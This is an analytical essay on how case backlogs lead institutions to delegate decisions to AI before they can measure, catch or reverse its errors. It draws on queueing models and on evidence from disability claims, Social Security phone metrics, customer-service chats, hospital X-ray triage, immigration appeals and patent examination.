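# How backlogs push institutions to hand decisions to AI before they can check it

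## What a backlog is, and when delegation to AI is premature

A backlog is the cases or tasks that an institution has received but not finished. Courts have backlogs of filings, benefits agencies of claims, hospitals of scans and referrals, and software teams of code changes awaiting review. AI systems can now draft or make many of the decisions involved, which gives an institution with more work than its staff can process a reason to use them. But the same shortage of staff leaves few people free to check what the systems produce.

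The state offices that decide American disability claims are an example of overload. Their examiners read an applicant's medical evidence and decide, on behalf of the federal Social Security Administration, whether the person qualifies for benefits. The administration's inspector general reported in *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (SSA OIG, 2025) that an average of 19% of full-time examiners left each year. Decisions fell from 2.2 million to 1.9 million, processing time rose from 121 to 219 days, and the number of pending claims rose by 96%.

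Those pending claims are the backlog. The arrival rate is the number of new cases per unit of time. Capacity is the hours of qualified human attention available per unit of time. In *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) count only the scarce people who can clear a case, such as senior reviewers. Utilisation is the share of capacity that incoming work uses, calculated as the arrival rate times the hours per case, divided by capacity.

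Suppose an office receives 100 claims a week, each claim takes two hours, and its examiners can supply 180 hours. Incoming work needs 200 hours, so utilisation is 111%. The examiners finish 90 claims, ten are left over, and after a year the backlog has grown by 520. At 100% or more it grows without limit. (Waits become long well before that point, because work arrives irregularly.)

### What an overloaded institution can do

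Six responses are open to such an office. It can hire, restrict intake, simplify its rules, prioritise, check less, or delegate.

Hiring raises capacity, but slowly. Graboyes and Selin (2023) point out in *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* that most federal agencies do not set their own funding and struggle to recruit and keep people who can decide cases. In the disability offices, inconsistent hiring authority stopped managers from replacing staff who had left, according to SSA OIG (2025). A new examiner needs more than two years to become proficient, according to the Social Security Advisory Board (SSAB, 2025). In the invented office above, the backlog would have grown by more than a thousand claims in that time.

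Restricting intake lowers the arrival rate but not the underlying need. *Rationing Services*, a chapter of Lipsky's 1980 book on front-line public servants, describes a New York welfare office that closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process that day. Seven welfare centres in the city tightened the application process, partly by demanding more documents, which cut their acceptance rates for new cases by 17%. Openly narrowing eligibility usually requires a change in the law, but an agency can make applying more tiresome without one, at the expense of the people who give up.

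Simpler rules reduce the hours each case needs, but the office often cannot change the rules alone. Prioritising is easier and can shorten the wait for urgent cases, but other cases then wait longer and the total amount of work stays the same.

An office can check claims less thoroughly without new funding, a new law or an announcement. If each examiner spends 12 minutes less on a claim, the invented office's backlog stops growing. If they spend 24 minutes less, the office clears the 520 extra claims in about 42 weeks. The loss of quality is harder to see than the queue. Lipsky argues that managers come under great pressure to serve more people with less attention to each when they cannot measure the value of a service and face high demand and tight budgets.

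Delegation to AI achieves the same result by taking over part of the examiner's work. A manager can often pay for a software licence from an existing budget and start a trial under existing powers, but can rarely add a post or an eligibility rule that way. Procurement and data-protection rules can still delay a tool for a long time. An office can also easily combine delegation with less checking, by having a system draft its decisions and then giving examiners less time to read each file.

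In *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (2023), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies automate routine tasks that involve little discretion, provided quality does not suffer, and consider pilot studies before making broad changes. Its examples are clerical tasks: opening case files, removing duplicate records and assigning cases to staff. ACUS also observed that when backlogs grow, applicants, Congress and the media press agencies to decide faster. Agencies find it hardest to wait for a pilot study when they are under this pressure.

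### Levels of delegation

Delegation here means giving an AI system any part in a decision. The parts differ a great deal in size.

| Level | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Sort | A mail program moves suspected spam into a separate folder. |
| Summarise | A meeting tool turns an hour's recording into a page of notes. |
| Draft | A customer-service tool writes a reply, which an employee edits and sends. |
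| Recommend | A pharmacy program warns of a drug interaction and suggests a substitute; the pharmacist chooses. |
| Decide with sign-off | An expenses system marks claims as approved, and a manager confirms them. |
| Decide alone | A bank's system blocks a suspicious card payment at once. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can require even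 a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Someone in the institution therefore chooses the level of delegation, whatever the size of the backlog or the capability of the model.

Some public offices already routinely let automated systems decide cases alone. The Social Security Administration (2026) reports that it has processed over 340,000 Medicare claims automatically, from application to decision, and that it is extending the method to certain retirement claims. The agency calls this automation and does not mention AI in its announcement, but the level of delegation does not depend on the technology used.

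An institution may delegate more to AI than its official level of delegation suggests. Sign-off means a person's formal approval of an AI draft or recommendation, whether or not the person examined it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that where volume is high, a nominally supervised system can turn into a rubber stamp, because the machine has already supplied the framing, the alternatives and the default answer. This happens partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it contradicts the evidence or one's own correct judgement. It also happens because reviewers lack time. Every reviewer has a review threshold, a level of suspected risk below which an AI output goes through unexamined, and a busy reviewer may set it high. Even modest levels of delegation deserve some suspicion. If an AI summary leaves out the one medical letter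 that supports a claim, the summary may have decided the case, even though an examiner wrote the refusal.

### Three questions

Delegation is premature when it comes before the institution can measure the system's errors, catch them in individual cases and reverse them. That gives three questions to ask of any deployment:

1. Does the institution know the error rate for its real mix of cases?
2. Can somebody catch an error in a single case?
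3. Can the institution undo the error?

A "no" to any of them is enough to make the delegation premature.

A test set should have the same mix of cases as the backlog because error rates vary with difficulty. Suppose a system gets 1% of routine claims wrong and 20% of complicated ones. On a test set with 5% complicated claims, its error rate is just under 2%. On a backlog with 20% complicated claims, the same system's error rate is 4.8%. Old backlogs may well contain more of the difficult cases if staff have been putting those aside.

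An institution can't answer the question from benchmark scores either. Bartolucci and Vivo note that it needs to know the share of errors that survive review in its particular workflow, which it can learn only by following cases after review. Some of those errors cause rework, meaning later human work to deal with the wrong decision, such as an appeal, a complaint or a repair. If the rework lands on customers, on another team or in next year's figures, the AI system looks cheaper than it is. Other errors go uncorrected because nobody challenges the decision, so they harm someone without appearing in the appeal statistics. To count uncorrected errors, somebody has to take a random sample of decisions and decide them again from the evidence.

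An office that measures a 2% error rate knows that about 20 of every thousand decisions are wrong, but not which 20. To catch one, a person with the time and authority to act must be able to see that something is wrong. That could be a reviewer with the full file, or an applicant whose letter gives the actual reasons. Oversight includes all the ways people detect, correct and stop wrong decisions, not only case-by-case review.

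Institutions can reverse some decisions more fully than others. An agency can pay missed benefits later, but that will not restore the flat a family lost in the meantime, and nobody can undo surgery.

Even the highest level of delegation is not always premature. Suppose a city lets an AI system renew parking permits on its own. The system can only approve applications, and anything doubtful goes to a clerk. For six weeks, clerks decided the same applications without seeing the system's answers, and they disagreed with 4 of its 2,000 approvals. A clerk re-checks a sample each month. Every renewal notice lists the address and vehicle so the resident or a traffic warden can spot a mistake, and the city can cancel a permit within a day.

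Suppose a housing office uses an AI system to draft refusals of emergency rent support, and an officer signs each one. The supplier tested the system on closed files from another city. Officers have four minutes per file and see a summary instead of the documents. The letter explains the refusal with a standard phrase, and an appeal takes five months, by which time many applicants have lost their homes. The office fails on all three questions even though an officer approves every decision. A signature is therefore a poor guide to whether delegation is premature. The same software could be acceptable in an office that had tested it on its own cases and could correct a refusal within the week.

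"Premature" describes what the institution knew and could do when it delegated. A premature deployment may still turn out well, and an office that fails the test may have been making worse decisions by hand, possibly without knowing its own error rate. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) surveys research showing that delegated decisions have replicated bias and invaded privacy, as well as research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail hearings. A fair assessment compares delegation with the process people would otherwise go through, including how long that process takes.

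### Delay also harms people

The objection to insisting on all three answers is that people suffer while the institution prepares them. There is good evidence that delay harms people who file disability claims. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) compares similar applicants whose waits differed because offices assigned them, more or less at random, to faster or slower examiners. An extra 2.1 months of initial processing reduced the share of applicants who later held substantial employment by 3.5%, and their later annual earnings by 5.1%, probably because people out of work lose skills, contacts or the habit of working.

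The figures on deaths and bankruptcies need more careful reading. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 109,725 applicants who died before a final decision on their appeal between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, or 1.2% of those who appealed in that period. It also counted about 48,000 who filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019, or 1.3%. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) warns that the deaths and bankruptcies may have had nothing to do with the disability claimed. ThinkAdvisor's *30,000 People Died Waiting on Social Security Disability Decisions in 2023* (2024) reports a later agency estimate with a similar caveat from the commissioner, who called the number a small percentage of those waiting. Disability applicants are often seriously ill, and some would have died during any wait, but a shorter queue would have given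 more of them a decision before they died.

So an institution that postpones delegation until its oversight is perfect also harms people. The strength of this argument depends on how the faster process changes the error rate. In Autor and colleagues' data, applicants whom the agency first refused spent on average more than 15 further months on appeals. Suppose, roughly, that delegation saves every applicant 2.1 months and each additional wrong refusal adds 15. The saving disappears once about 14% of applicants receive a wrong refusal they would not otherwise have had. If the share were far lower, the average applicant would be better off, but the harm would fall entirely on a few people, some of whom would never appeal. That is a reason to delegate reversible decisions early and the others later, but a weak reason to skip measuring the error rate, because without it nobody can tell whether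 the added delays outweigh the time saved.

### Other reasons to automate

Institutions also automate for reasons that have little to do with a queue, and in real cases the motives mix.

Budget cuts are the hardest to separate from backlogs, because they cause backlogs and also make agencies want cheaper processing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, reports in CBPP (2026) that the Social Security Administration forced out thousands of experienced employees and blocked nearly all hiring. It also reports that pending disability hearings rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. But by the agency's own figures, the backlog of initial claims fell over roughly the same years, from nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000. An AI tool introduced there could be a response to the backlog, the lost staff, or both.

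Campaigns against fraud can also cause backlogs. Graboyes and Selin found that efforts to recover overpayments from healthcare providers contributed to the backlog of Medicare appeals. Software that an agency buys to find suspect payments may therefore create a backlog that later justifies buying more software. Suppliers sometimes offer a product before anyone has measured how long people are waiting, and a company with no backlog may automate because its rival did.

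Dates and figures help show whether an institution adopted the tool to clear a backlog or mainly to spend less. They can establish whether arrivals exceeded capacity before the tool was adopted, and whether managers then tracked waiting times or money saved. The motive matters because the hours the tool frees can go into checking its output if the backlog is the real concern, but a management that mainly wants to spend less will use them to cut posts.

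## When AI shortens a queue and when it lengthens it

An AI tool frees staff hours only if checking its drafts and repairing the errors that slip through takes less time than doing the work by hand. Even a tool that passes this test can make people wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo explain why with a model of a single reviewing team that every case needs. On the manual route the team does all the work. On the AI route the system writes a draft at almost no human cost, a reviewer spends r hours checking it, and some errors escape the check and return as rework. One AI-assisted case therefore takes this many hours of human time:

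T_A = r + MR

M equals 1 if an error escapes and comes back, and 0 if not. R is the number of hours the rework then takes.

In the paper's worked example, a reviewer spends half an hour checking each draft, and 15% of cases come back for rework, which takes about 2.3 hours on average. The average AI-assisted case therefore takes 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, 15% less than the one hour a manual case takes. Most AI-assisted cases take exactly half an hour, but the ones that come back take nearly three hours in all.

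### Why uneven work makes people wait

Suppose one clerk handles cases that all take 60 minutes, and another handles equal numbers of 10-minute and 110-minute cases. Both average an hour per case. Somebody who arrives while the first clerk is busy waits an average of 30 minutes for the current case to end. The second clerk spends 110 of every 120 working minutes on long cases, so a new arrival will probably come during one. The average wait for the current case to end is 51 minutes, and everyone further back in the queue waits longer too.

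The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result of queueing theory from the early 1930s, puts a number on this effect. It applies when cases arrive at random and the team takes them one at a time:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

W is the average wait before anyone starts on a case, C is capacity, and m is the average human time per case. Utilisation, ρ, equals λm/C, where λ is the arrival rate. The squared coefficient of variation, c², is the variance of the time per case divided by the square of the average time. It measures how uneven the work is, and is zero if every case takes equally long.

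The ρ term grows steeply as an office fills up, from 1 at 50% utilisation to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. An AI tool that shortens the average case lowers both this term and m/C, but a tool that makes the work more uneven raises the middle term. If a tool does both, the wait gets shorter only if the first effect is larger.

In the example, c² is 0.10 for manual work and 1.25 for the AI route. Capacity is one hour of attention per working hour, and an arrival rate of 0.5 means one new case every two hours.

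| New cases per hour | Utilisation, manual | Utilisation, AI | Average wait, manual | Average wait, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 43% | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 76% | 65% | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 90% | 77% | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |
| 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 10.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 1.10 | 110% | 94% | grows without limit | 13.8 hours |

At 0.5 cases an hour, the AI route saves 15% of the work but makes people wait 29% longer. The team has time to spare, so saving a few minutes per case barely shortens the wait, while an occasional three-hour case holds up everyone behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and slower queues the variance wedge. At 0.9 cases an hour, the same tool cuts the wait by more than a third, because the team is close to overload and the tool reduces its workload. Waits are equal on the two routes at about 0.76 cases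 an hour.

So AI shortens waiting times most in offices that are already close to overload. This makes careful adoption harder, because an office running at 95% of capacity has almost no time to test a tool, while a half-idle office has the time but may get no faster by using it.

The AI route's advantage near overload is fairly secure, because it comes mainly from the lower average time. Its disadvantage in quiet offices is less certain, because it depends on manual work being very regular. Bartolucci and Vivo use a manual c² of 0.5 in another calculation, and with that figure the crossing point drops from 0.76 to about 0.36. If manual work were as uneven as the AI route, the AI route would be faster at every load.

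The formula also assumes that the reviewer does any rework on the spot. If rework came back later as a separate task, arriving at random, the average wait at 0.5 cases an hour would be about 0.55 hours, the same as for manual work, although a case that came back would wait twice. Bursts of arrivals lengthen both queues. Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to make the variance wedge worse, but the approximation their paper gives for bursts produces the opposite result in this example. If the gaps between arrivals have a squared coefficient of variation of 3 instead of 1, the AI route has the shorter wait at every load, though the approximation is least reliable in quiet offices. A manager with a lightly loaded team should therefore measure how uneven the work is before expecting AI to shorten or lengthen the queue.

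### Stopping the growth of a backlog

Above one new case an hour, the manual office in the example cannot keep up. Whether AI can rescue it depends on the average time per case and not on the variation. The smallest share of cases that must go through the AI route to stop the backlog growing is

x_c = (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

τ_H and τ_A are the average human hours per case on the manual and AI routes. The numerator is the shortage, the hours of work that arrive each hour beyond what the team can do. The denominator is the number of hours the office would save each hour by sending every new case through AI. At 1.1 cases an hour, the shortage is 0.1 hours and the possible saving is 0.165 hours, so about 61% of cases must take the AI route.

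If review plus expected rework takes as long as manual work, no share of cases sent to the AI will let the team keep up, however quickly the system writes its drafts. This team also can't keep up with more than 1.18 new cases an hour, even if it sends every case to the AI.

Stopping the growth does not clear the cases already waiting. Only the capacity left over after new arrivals can do that, and a rescued office may have very little left over. With every case on the AI route, the time to clear a backlog is

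backlog × τ_A / (C − λτ_A)

Suppose 1,000 cases are waiting and 1.1 more arrive every hour. New cases take up 0.935 of each working hour, which leaves 0.065 for the old ones. The old cases need 850 hours of work, so clearing them takes about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of 40-hour weeks. If the office sends only 70% of its cases through AI, the backlog no longer grows, but clearing it takes about 58,000 hours.

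Now suppose, for illustration, that the manager halves the review time to 0.25 hours and the share of cases with an escaped error rises from 15% to 20%. The average case now takes 0.72 hours, including rework. New arrivals use 79% of capacity, and the office clears its backlog in about 3,400 hours, a little over a year and a half. That is almost three quarters less than the original 13,000 hours. Over those 13,000 hours, about 770 more cases would go out with an error and come back.

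This creates a strong incentive to check less, because even a small saving per case is large compared with the little spare capacity there was before. But if halving the review pushed escaped errors above about 26%, the extra rework would use up the saving and the backlog would take longer to clear than before. Above about 28%, the backlog would start to grow again.

But the limit may be far off. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that errors fall exponentially with review time, so each further minute catches fewer than the last. If the invented 15% and 20% fit such a curve, and enough review would eventually catch every error, then about 27% of cases would come back with no checking. The office would then clear its backlog in roughly 2,000 hours, faster than with any amount of checking.

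That result follows because clearing time measures only staff work. A wrongly refused applicant adds 2.3 hours to the total, whatever the refusal did to them. When Bartolucci and Vivo add a separate penalty for each error that escapes review, some review becomes worthwhile again, though less of it as the queue gets longer.

### Errors that stay out of the queue

The calculation so far assumes that every escaped error comes back to the team that made it. Suppose only half do, because the other people affected never complain. The system is no more accurate and reviewers still spend half an hour on each draft, but the average case now appears to take 0.675 hours, and the team clears the 1,000 old cases in about 2,600 hours instead of 13,000. If nobody complained, it would clear them in about 1,100. Uncorrected errors make a queue look healthy, and the effect is largest in an overloaded office,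 where every hour not spent on rework goes to old cases.

When errors come back late, the backlog can still shrink for a while. If appeals take six months to arrive, the team spends half an hour on each case and nothing on rework during that time. It finishes 2,080 cases and cuts its backlog from 1,000 to 64. A manager who evaluates the tool at that point will probably call it a success, but about 312 of the finished cases have yet to come back, and they will take about 730 hours to redo. *Prioritizing Recurrent Services* (2025), a study of queues in which customers return, warns that ignoring returns can bias both the analysis and the decisions based on it. When congestion is light, the study favours giving priority to customers with a lower return rate, because the future work created by serving them then matters more than the immediate queue.

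The US Social Security Administration's phone line shows how a queue can look better than it is even when every published number is accurate. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency's main measure, the average time callers actively spend on hold before speaking to an employee, fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. The inspector general confirmed the figures and found that service had improved.

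However, the agency counts anyone who accepts its first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025, callers waited about an hour for a callback, while those who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average for an employee to answer. The averages also leave out about 25 million calls that ended without service during the year. 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different* reports that Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, later confirmed to lawmakers that callbacks count as zero but said they generally take under 30 minutes.

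The survey leaves a bigger gap for anyone trying to count rework. The agency asks callers afterwards whether it resolved their problem, and 87% of those who answered said it did so on the first contact. People who dealt only with the automated system do not get this survey, though they can leave feedback on the agency's website. Someone who got a wrong answer from that system might call again, visit a local office or give up, and the resolution rate would not change. Automation also explains only part of the drop in hold times. The average fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 local-office employees a day to the phones. SSA OIG did not audit what happened to the work those employees left behind.

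### Field evidence on speed and rework

Bartolucci and Vivo's figures are illustrations, so the model still has to be tested on data from real workplaces. One of the closest tests comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In early 2024 the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents, chosen at random. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1% and raised customers' ratings, but had no measurable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

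In the model's terms, handling time fell a little and the average rate of return showed no sign of rising, which is a small but real gain. The exception was the fifth of agents whom customers had rated highest beforehand. For them, going from no use of the assistant to using it in every chat raised repeat contacts by 4.1 percentage points. These agents used it in only 18% of chats, so the actual increase was about 0.9 points. They also spent longer away in other customers' chats, and Ni and colleagues suspect that this disrupted the conversation.

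The experiment provides only limited evidence about queues. Agents handled nearly three chats at once, so a chat that ended 4.1% sooner did not necessarily take 4.1% less of an agent's attention. The experiment also measured chat length, ratings and repeat contacts, but not how long customers waited for an agent.

In the experiment, customers made contact again about the same issue after 38% of all chats, most of which agents had written without AI. The worked example gives its manual route a c² of 0.10, which leaves almost no room for such rework, so the example probably makes AI look worse by comparison than it would in an office like Taobao's. An institution that counts rework only for AI-assisted cases will make the same mistake.

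### More than one bottleneck

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the organisation as a single team with one stock of attention. Real cases usually pass through several stages, and speeding up one may only move the wait to the next. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this at five English hospital trusts in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. On randomly chosen days, an AI system flagged suspicious X-rays for immediate reporting. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without the flags, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly.

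The likely explanation for the trial's result is that hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and to arrange the later tests. The system only changed the order of the work, so the trial provides no evidence about rework, but it is a good reason to measure the wait for the final outcome rather than the wait at the stage where the AI is used. A similar shift can happen within one team. Bartolucci and Vivo note that AI may take over routine drafting from junior staff while adding to the checking that only senior staff can do. An average over the whole team would hide the senior staff's overload.

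The model also treats reviewers' skill and the AI's quality as fixed. Reviewers who rarely handle a case from start to finish may lose practice, which would raise the share of errors that escape. The AI may improve as people correct it, but a backlog can slow that improvement. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms where human reviews of posts also train the system, so corrections arrive late when the review queue is congested.

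Another assumption is that reviewers receive a predictable flow of drafts. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models demand for experts as depending on how many there are. When an AI system's work fails a test, the system can either try a repair or ask a specialist to find the fault. Adding specialists may increase requests, because help arrives sooner. It may also reduce the hours of specialist work, because the system can safely try a repair first if a specialist will be free when the repair fails. So an office that plans its staffing from last year's requests may end up with too many specialists or too few.

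The same authors simulated a queue built from 177 real software defects. Asking for a diagnosis on selected tasks raised the share finished on time by 3.27 percentage points compared with leaving all repairs to the machine. Value after costs rose by 1.85% on average, but that gain was uncertain across software projects.

### When the AI decides most cases alone

In all the examples so far, a person sees every case or at least every draft. In many other services, such as chatbots, IT helpdesks and fraud filters, the machine handles what it can and passes the rest to staff. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models this arrangement as a choice between relying on the machine and using limited human time. An institution that works this way can always stop its human queue from growing by passing on fewer cases, so a stable queue is not evidence of adequate checking.

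Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how such a system should choose which cases to pass to people when its reliability changes over time. Their cost-minimising rule passes on fewer cases as the queue grows and more as the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments conflict when the queue grows and reliability falls at the same time. Say an office receives 100 cases a day and its staff can review 30. Normally the riskiest 20 need a person, but then the mix of cases changes, the AI makes more mistakes, and 40 do. Passing on all 40 adds ten cases a day to the backlog, while passing on only 30 leaves the AI to decide ten that need a person. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of arrivals and declining reliability, no rule can maintain the safety standard and also stop the queue from growing without limit.

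Growth in the AI's output has a similar effect even if the AI remains as reliable as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once an economy uses more AI than its experts can verify, further deployment lowers the share of output that anyone has checked.

An institution can set the amount of checking regardless of how long the queue is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a firm cap on the review hours worked in each period, with any excess work held for later. Reviewers then never have to rush, however much arrives. But the cap adds no capacity, and if the admitted work keeps requiring more hours than the cap allows, the backlog grows just as it did before the institution bought the software.

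## Why overloaded reviewers check less

A manager can cut review time for a whole office, but scrutiny can also fall when individual reviewers choose which drafts to read closely and which to let through. Bartolucci and Vivo model that choice. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft, notices warning signs such as vague citations or a missing calculation, and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. The reviewer then decides how long to check the draft, if at all.

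### The review threshold

Checking has a cost, because everyone else in the queue waits while the reviewer reads. In the model, θ is the cost of one hour of reviewer time. The benefit of that hour depends on K, the loss if an error escapes, and on κ, which measures how fast checking removes the remaining risk. At the start of a review, the expected loss falls at a rate of κKπ per hour. Starting is worthwhile only if that rate is higher than θ, so the review threshold is

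π* = θ/(κK)

A draft with a suspected risk below π* goes through unexamined. The reviewer checks a riskier draft for

r = (1/κ) × ln(π/π*)

hours and stops once the remaining risk has fallen to π*, because any further delay would cost more than the errors it prevented. So when the threshold rises, reviewers skip drafts they would once have read, and they also leave more risk in the ones they do read.

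A draft is worth checking only if its risk of error is above a threshold. That threshold is lower when reviewers find errors quickly or a mistake would do more harm, and higher when the queue is busy, because each hour of reading then delays more people. In the paper's worked example, the harm from a mistake (K) and the rate at which reviewers find errors (κ) are both 2, so about 21 minutes of checking halves the risk in a draft. When the mix shifts towards riskier drafts, the delay caused by an hour of review (θ) rises from 0.426 to 1.316 and the threshold from about 11% to 33%, even though no more drafts arrive. This happens because riskier drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, which lengthens the queue.

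The last column of the table shows the effect of load alone, keeping the original mix and raising arrivals by a third. Bartolucci and Vivo report θ, the threshold and utilisation for the other two columns, and the remaining figures follow from their equations.

| | Original mix | Riskier mix | Original mix, more arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts arriving per hour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cost of reviewer time, θ | 0.43 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
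| Review threshold | 11% | 33% | 30% |
| Drafts that nobody examines | 25% | 10% | 46% |
| Check of a draft with 50% suspected risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average check, all drafts | 32 minutes | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 9% | 32% | 22% |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% | 52% |

With more arrivals, the average check becomes almost two thirds shorter, and the share of drafts that go out with an error more than doubles. Reviewers stay about as busy as before because they absorb the extra work by checking less, so a manager who watches only how busy they are would probably miss the change. With the riskier mix, reviewers skip fewer drafts than before because fewer look safe, but they spend only about a quarter as long on a doubtful draft.

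The size of these changes depends on invented numbers. Before anyone checks them, about 40% of the drafts in the original mix and about 67% of those in the riskier mix contain an error, so the example describes a very poor tool. Bartolucci and Vivo also note that a rise in arrivals will plausibly raise θ but may not always do so.

The reviewer in this model checks less because, given the queue, reading every draft carefully would do more harm through delay than it prevented in errors, not because of laziness or too much trust. But that conclusion depends on whose losses K includes. An office that counts only its own rework, and not the errors that nobody contests, will set K too low, and halving K doubles the threshold if θ stays the same. A reviewer with a daily quota may also value time in a way that has little to do with how much the people in the queue suffer from waiting.

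The rule also depends on how well the reviewer can tell which drafts to suspect. A fluent draft with a well-hidden error looks safe, so the reviewer may approve it without checking, even on a quiet day.

### Appeals courts after a sudden flood of cases

Some of the best evidence that workload affects scrutiny comes from decisions made without AI. In February 2002 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals in deportation and asylum cases. A month later the board extended a "streamlined" procedure to most of its work. Three members had normally decided each case, but the procedure let a single member uphold a decision without giving reasons.

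The board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, over half came without an explanation, and a larger share of the people who lost appealed to the federal courts. The Justice Department had reduced its backlog partly by checking less, and much of the work moved to the federal courts, which had no say in the change.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) treats what followed as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group largely alone. About three quarters of these immigrants had first gone before immigration judges in the territory of two federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Caseloads in those two courts jumped by more than 40%, while the other nine regional courts in the comparison received far fewer extra cases. Congress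 had created no new appeals judgeships since 1990.

Huang measured outcomes in civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries, civil rights and copyright. He did not use the immigration cases because the streamlining had changed their quality as well as their number. Civil appeals come from federal district courts, which immigration appeals bypass, so the extra immigration cases could affect civil appeals only by taking up the appeals courts' time.

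Three years into the surge, the reversal rate for civil judgments in both courts was about four percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. (Huang counts partial reversals and cases sent back for a new decision as reversals.) The rates before the surge were about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth, so this was a drop of roughly a third. In private disputes where every party had a lawyer, the drop was between 3.6 and 6.7 points. That group excludes government cases, where the surge might have distracted the government's own lawyers.

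During an earlier staffing crisis, reversals in the Second Circuit fell as seats emptied. By early 1998, five of the court's thirteen judgeships were vacant, and its chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals rebounded once the Senate filled four of the vacancies later that year. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents. A change in legal doctrine is also unlikely, since it would have had to be undone within about two years.

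Only two courts received the flood, so the four-point estimate is probably less certain than its published margin of error suggests. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the effect appeared in both courts and again in the vacancy episode, while the neighbouring Third Circuit stayed steady throughout.

The court records do not show who checked less, or how. Judges may have read less closely, staff lawyers may have filtered cases differently, or the courts may have allowed less oral argument. Huang also leaves open whether the missing reversals would have been correct. An appeals court has an advantage over a trial judge partly because it has more time to think, so a court without that time might reasonably defer more often.

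Civil appeals kept arriving at about the same rate, so people outside the courts seem not to have noticed that review had become less strict. Huang argues that the Supreme Court also has difficulty detecting such a change, because an overloaded court can keep citing the same legal standards while applying them less strictly. An institution that measures its scrutiny by its written procedures would have the same difficulty.

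### Patent examiners with half the time

The two courts had more cases and the same number of people. American patent examiners provide a more direct test of the effect of having less time, because the Patent and Trademark Office gives them fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 of the federal pay scale and 23.4 hours at grade 14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

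Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications from roughly the decade after 2001. Supervisors assign most applications within a technical field at random, so a newly promoted examiner should not receive better ones. As the time per application roughly halved, examiners' grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The average grant rate over the period was 68%.

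Granting a patent is quicker than rejecting it, because the law requires an examiner to grant unless they can state a reason for rejection, and good reasons take work. To reject an invention as obvious, for example, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier publications and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. As examiners were promoted from grade 7 to grade 14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in granted patents, which suggests that they searched less.

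Four years after the grant, owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to have renewed a patent that an examiner approved at grade 14 than one the same examiner approved at grade 7. An abandoned patent is not necessarily invalid, but the pattern fits the idea that hurried examiners approved weaker applications.

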